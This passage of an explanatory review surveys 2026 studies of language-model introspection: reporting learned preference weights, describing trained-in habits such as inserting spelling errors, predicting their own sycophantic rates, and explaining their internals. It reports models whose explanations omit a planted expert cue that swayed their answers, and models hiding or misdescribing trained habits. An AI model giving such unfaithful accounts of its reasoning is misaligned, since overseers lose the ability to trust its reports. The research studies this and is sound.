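The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights each model had learned. The learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.

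The researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, using separate conversations so that the models could not refer to their earlier choices. The answers correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the mini model. For the original models, which had not been trained on the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from common sense about what people like in a condo.

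Training in self-report improved the answers. Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the correct weights for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For GPT-4o, the share of variation that the two sets of numbers have in common, which is the square of the correlation, rose from 29% to 55%. The highest correlation researchers have found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

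The training also made the models better at reporting preferences that the researchers had not trained into them. When the models chose on behalf of new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This makes it less likely that the models had only learned to recite weights from their fine-tuning.

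Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models found the weights by introspection. The models may instead have learned what Macbeth likes, as a reader might after seeing him make 50 choices, and used this knowledge both to choose for him and to describe him. Their reports would then be accurate, but they would describe a character rather than how the model reaches a decision.

### Models that don't volunteer a description

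Models do much worse when the question doesn't point to the behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models hundreds of different habits, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling, and asked them open questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. Three sizes of the open model Qwen3 described their habit less than 10% of the time. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on models with many different habits to make each model describe its own. When tested with an adapter on habits left out of the adapter's training, the smallest model described its habit 38% of the time and the largest 77%.

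Models are also poor at predicting behaviour that nobody has deliberately trained into them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The average correlation between these predictions and the models' measured behaviour in different situations was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but was just as high, at 0.28, when the researchers asked the models about capable AI agents in general. A model's behaviour correlated more strongly with other models' predictions about themselves (0.35) than with its own predictions.

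These models seem to have described a typical AI assistant, much as Haiku described a typical way to add. The results need not conflict with Plunkett and colleagues' results for Macbeth's condos. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to have randomly varied preferences, so a generic answer would have been useless. Each of their questions also concerned one kind of decision, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates of behaviour across many situations.

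Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training changed that behaviour. For example, a model might give in to 30% of objections and learn to report that figure, while the training lowers the actual rate to 20%. The model would then be reporting its old rate. This resembles a skill drifting while the explanation of it stays the same, except that here the change is caused by training the model to describe itself.

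### Models trained to explain their own workings

The studies above compare a model's words with its choices. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compared explanations with facts about the network's internal workings and the causes of its answers. They fine-tuned models to answer three kinds of question, using established research methods to find the correct answers:

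- **What does a pattern of internal activity represent?** The correct answer was a label, such as "city names", that another AI system had written after examining the text that activated the pattern.
- **What happens if part of the internal state changes?** The researchers replaced part of the network's state while it processed "Paris is the capital of" with the corresponding part from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy.
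- **What happens without a hint?** They removed a hint such as "The answer is B" from a multiple-choice question and recorded the new answer.

To test whether a model can explain itself better than other models can, the researchers trained different models to explain the same target. The table shows how often each model got the whole answer right on the second and third kinds of question.

| Question | Model explained | Trained copy of the same model | Different trained model | Same model, untrained |
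|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed internal state | Qwen3-8B | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Changed internal state | Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 42% | 3% |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 83% | 58% | 9% |
| Removed hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 57% | 8% |

A trained copy did better every time, even though Llama was the weaker explainer overall. Without training, both models did very badly. Untrained Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 9% of cases, but removing it changed the answer in roughly half.

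On patterns of internal activity in Llama-3.1-8B, a trained copy of the same model scored 76 out of 100. Qwen3-8B scored 70, and a Llama model with almost nine times as many weights scored at most 74. But two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77. The base version of Google's Gemma 2 9B scored only 43 on its own patterns, while a version trained further to follow instructions scored 57 on the same patterns. The advantage therefore seems to come from similar internal representations, which a relative can share, and general ability matters too.

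The scores for internal patterns also depend on imperfect labels. Li and colleagues examined 100 explanations that had scored zero. They attributed more than 40% of the failures to poor labels and just over a quarter to clear mistakes by the explaining model.

A model may be able to predict the effect of removing a hint without knowing how the hint works. Plunkett and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier study of self-prediction, because a model can work out what its answer would be and then report it. A copy of the same model would be good at this because it tends to give the same answers. Similarly, someone asked whether they would order the soup if it were cheaper can imagine the menu and answer correctly without being able to say how they weigh price against taste.

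### Explanations that follow a changing model

Li and colleagues kept the target model fixed and trained a separate copy to explain it. This left open what happens when the model giving the explanations changes too. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this with Qwen3-8B, again asking how its answers would change without a hint. They based the correct explanations on the original model's behaviour and never updated them, so any change in behaviour during training would make some of them outdated.

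Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it. According to the training explanation, removing the hint changes the answer to B. By the end of training, the model answers B with or without the hint. It would still predict a change if it had memorised the explanation, but not if it had learned to describe its current behaviour.

Guo and colleagues tested the trained model on new questions. When its original and current behaviour called for different explanations, it favoured the one that fit its current behaviour 79% of the time. They found the same tendency when they asked the model whether it would judge a person differently if the story were told in the first person (82%), and whether it would refuse a request from a different kind of user (63%).

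This happened only when the training also discouraged large changes in behaviour. The loss had two parts:

loss = explanation loss + *λ* × change in behaviour.

The number *λ* (lambda) sets the penalty for behaving differently from the original model. With *λ* at 0, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. A *λ* of about 0.005 was enough to make them fit the current model better. Guo and colleagues suggest that the training explanations must remain mostly true of the model as it changes, but their experiments with different learning rates gave some evidence against this.

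They also report that when they trained the model on other tasks at the same time, its explanations changed to match its new behaviour without new examples. This is the strongest evidence here that a model's explanations can reflect a change it was not trained to describe. But the models had been trained to explain themselves, which may not be true of ordinary models, and the explanations were still predictions about answers.

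### What evidence an explanation would need

A correct explanation may come from the computation that produced the answer, or the model may reconstruct it afterwards. Guo and colleagues looked for a connection by changing parts of the network's internal state and measuring the effects on the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the model trained without it.

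In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong answer. This made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that answer. He then asked the models to explain their choices. In three of the four models he eventually tested, fewer than 2% of explanations mentioned the expert. In the other, 6.4% did.

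The cue could influence the explanation without appearing in it, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell whether the two are connected. Eftekharizadeh describes three findings that researchers often take as evidence of a connection, and a control for each.

| Finding | Another possible reason | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few parts of the network carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation | These parts matter for writing any text | Test random parts of a similar kind |
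| Copying internal states from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation | Copying in any states would change it | Copy states from a run with a different cue |
| The internal state reveals which answer the expert picked, and editing that information changes the explanation | The edit disturbs the network in a general way | Make a similar edit based on scrambled cue labels |

Copying states from a run with the original cue moved the explanation by 0.194 on his scale. In the control, copying them from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which cue the states came from.

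In Llama-3.2-3B, he could identify the cue very accurately from the model's internal state, and removing this information changed the explanation slightly but reliably. A similar random edit did not reproduce the effect, but an edit based on scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it, so most of the effect may have been unrelated to the cue.

Passing these controls isn't enough. Llama-3.2-1B passed on one measure, but the edit based on the real cue was about three times as large as the edit based on scrambled labels and about 12 times as large as the random edit. The experiment also simultaneously changed which answer the expert picked and whether the expert agreed with the answer the model was explaining. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that a connection is "not established", because the cue could affect explanations by an untested route.

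By this standard, the correlation Guo and colleagues found suggests, but doesn't establish, that the explanation uses the reason for the answer. Some parts of a network may affect almost everything it writes, which would produce a correlation even if the explanation didn't use that reason. The lower correlation in the other model makes this less likely to account for the whole correlation. To rule it out, they could also copy in states from questions where the hint has the same effect, and check that the explanation stays the same.

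### Why a procedure may be harder to report

These studies are evidence that a model's explanation can change when its behaviour does. But they mostly concern preferences, habits and sensitivity to hints, which are much simpler to describe than a procedure. For example, a model can correctly answer "risk" without being able to describe any of the steps that led to a risky choice.

Even an exact report of Macbeth's weights would not show how the model uses them to choose. It could score each condo and compare the totals, 22 and 16. Or it could compare the condos one attribute at a time, getting 60 × 0.5 = 30 for ceiling height and −40 × 0.6 = −24 for walkability, and add these to find that A is ahead by 6. Both methods use the same weights and always lead to the same choice, but their intermediate results differ.

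A familiar procedure such as addition also has a standard explanation, which Macbeth's random weights did not. A model might therefore report its new preferences about condos correctly but still describe the textbook method when asked how it adds.

None of these researchers taught a model a multi-step method and then tracked how both the method and the model's explanation of it changed. They could do so by taking a model that already follows an invented program, such as Blaankle, and training it further on answers alone. During this training, they would regularly ask the model how it got its answers and check which steps the network still used. If the model kept describing a step that the network no longer used, its method would have drifted while its explanation stayed the same.
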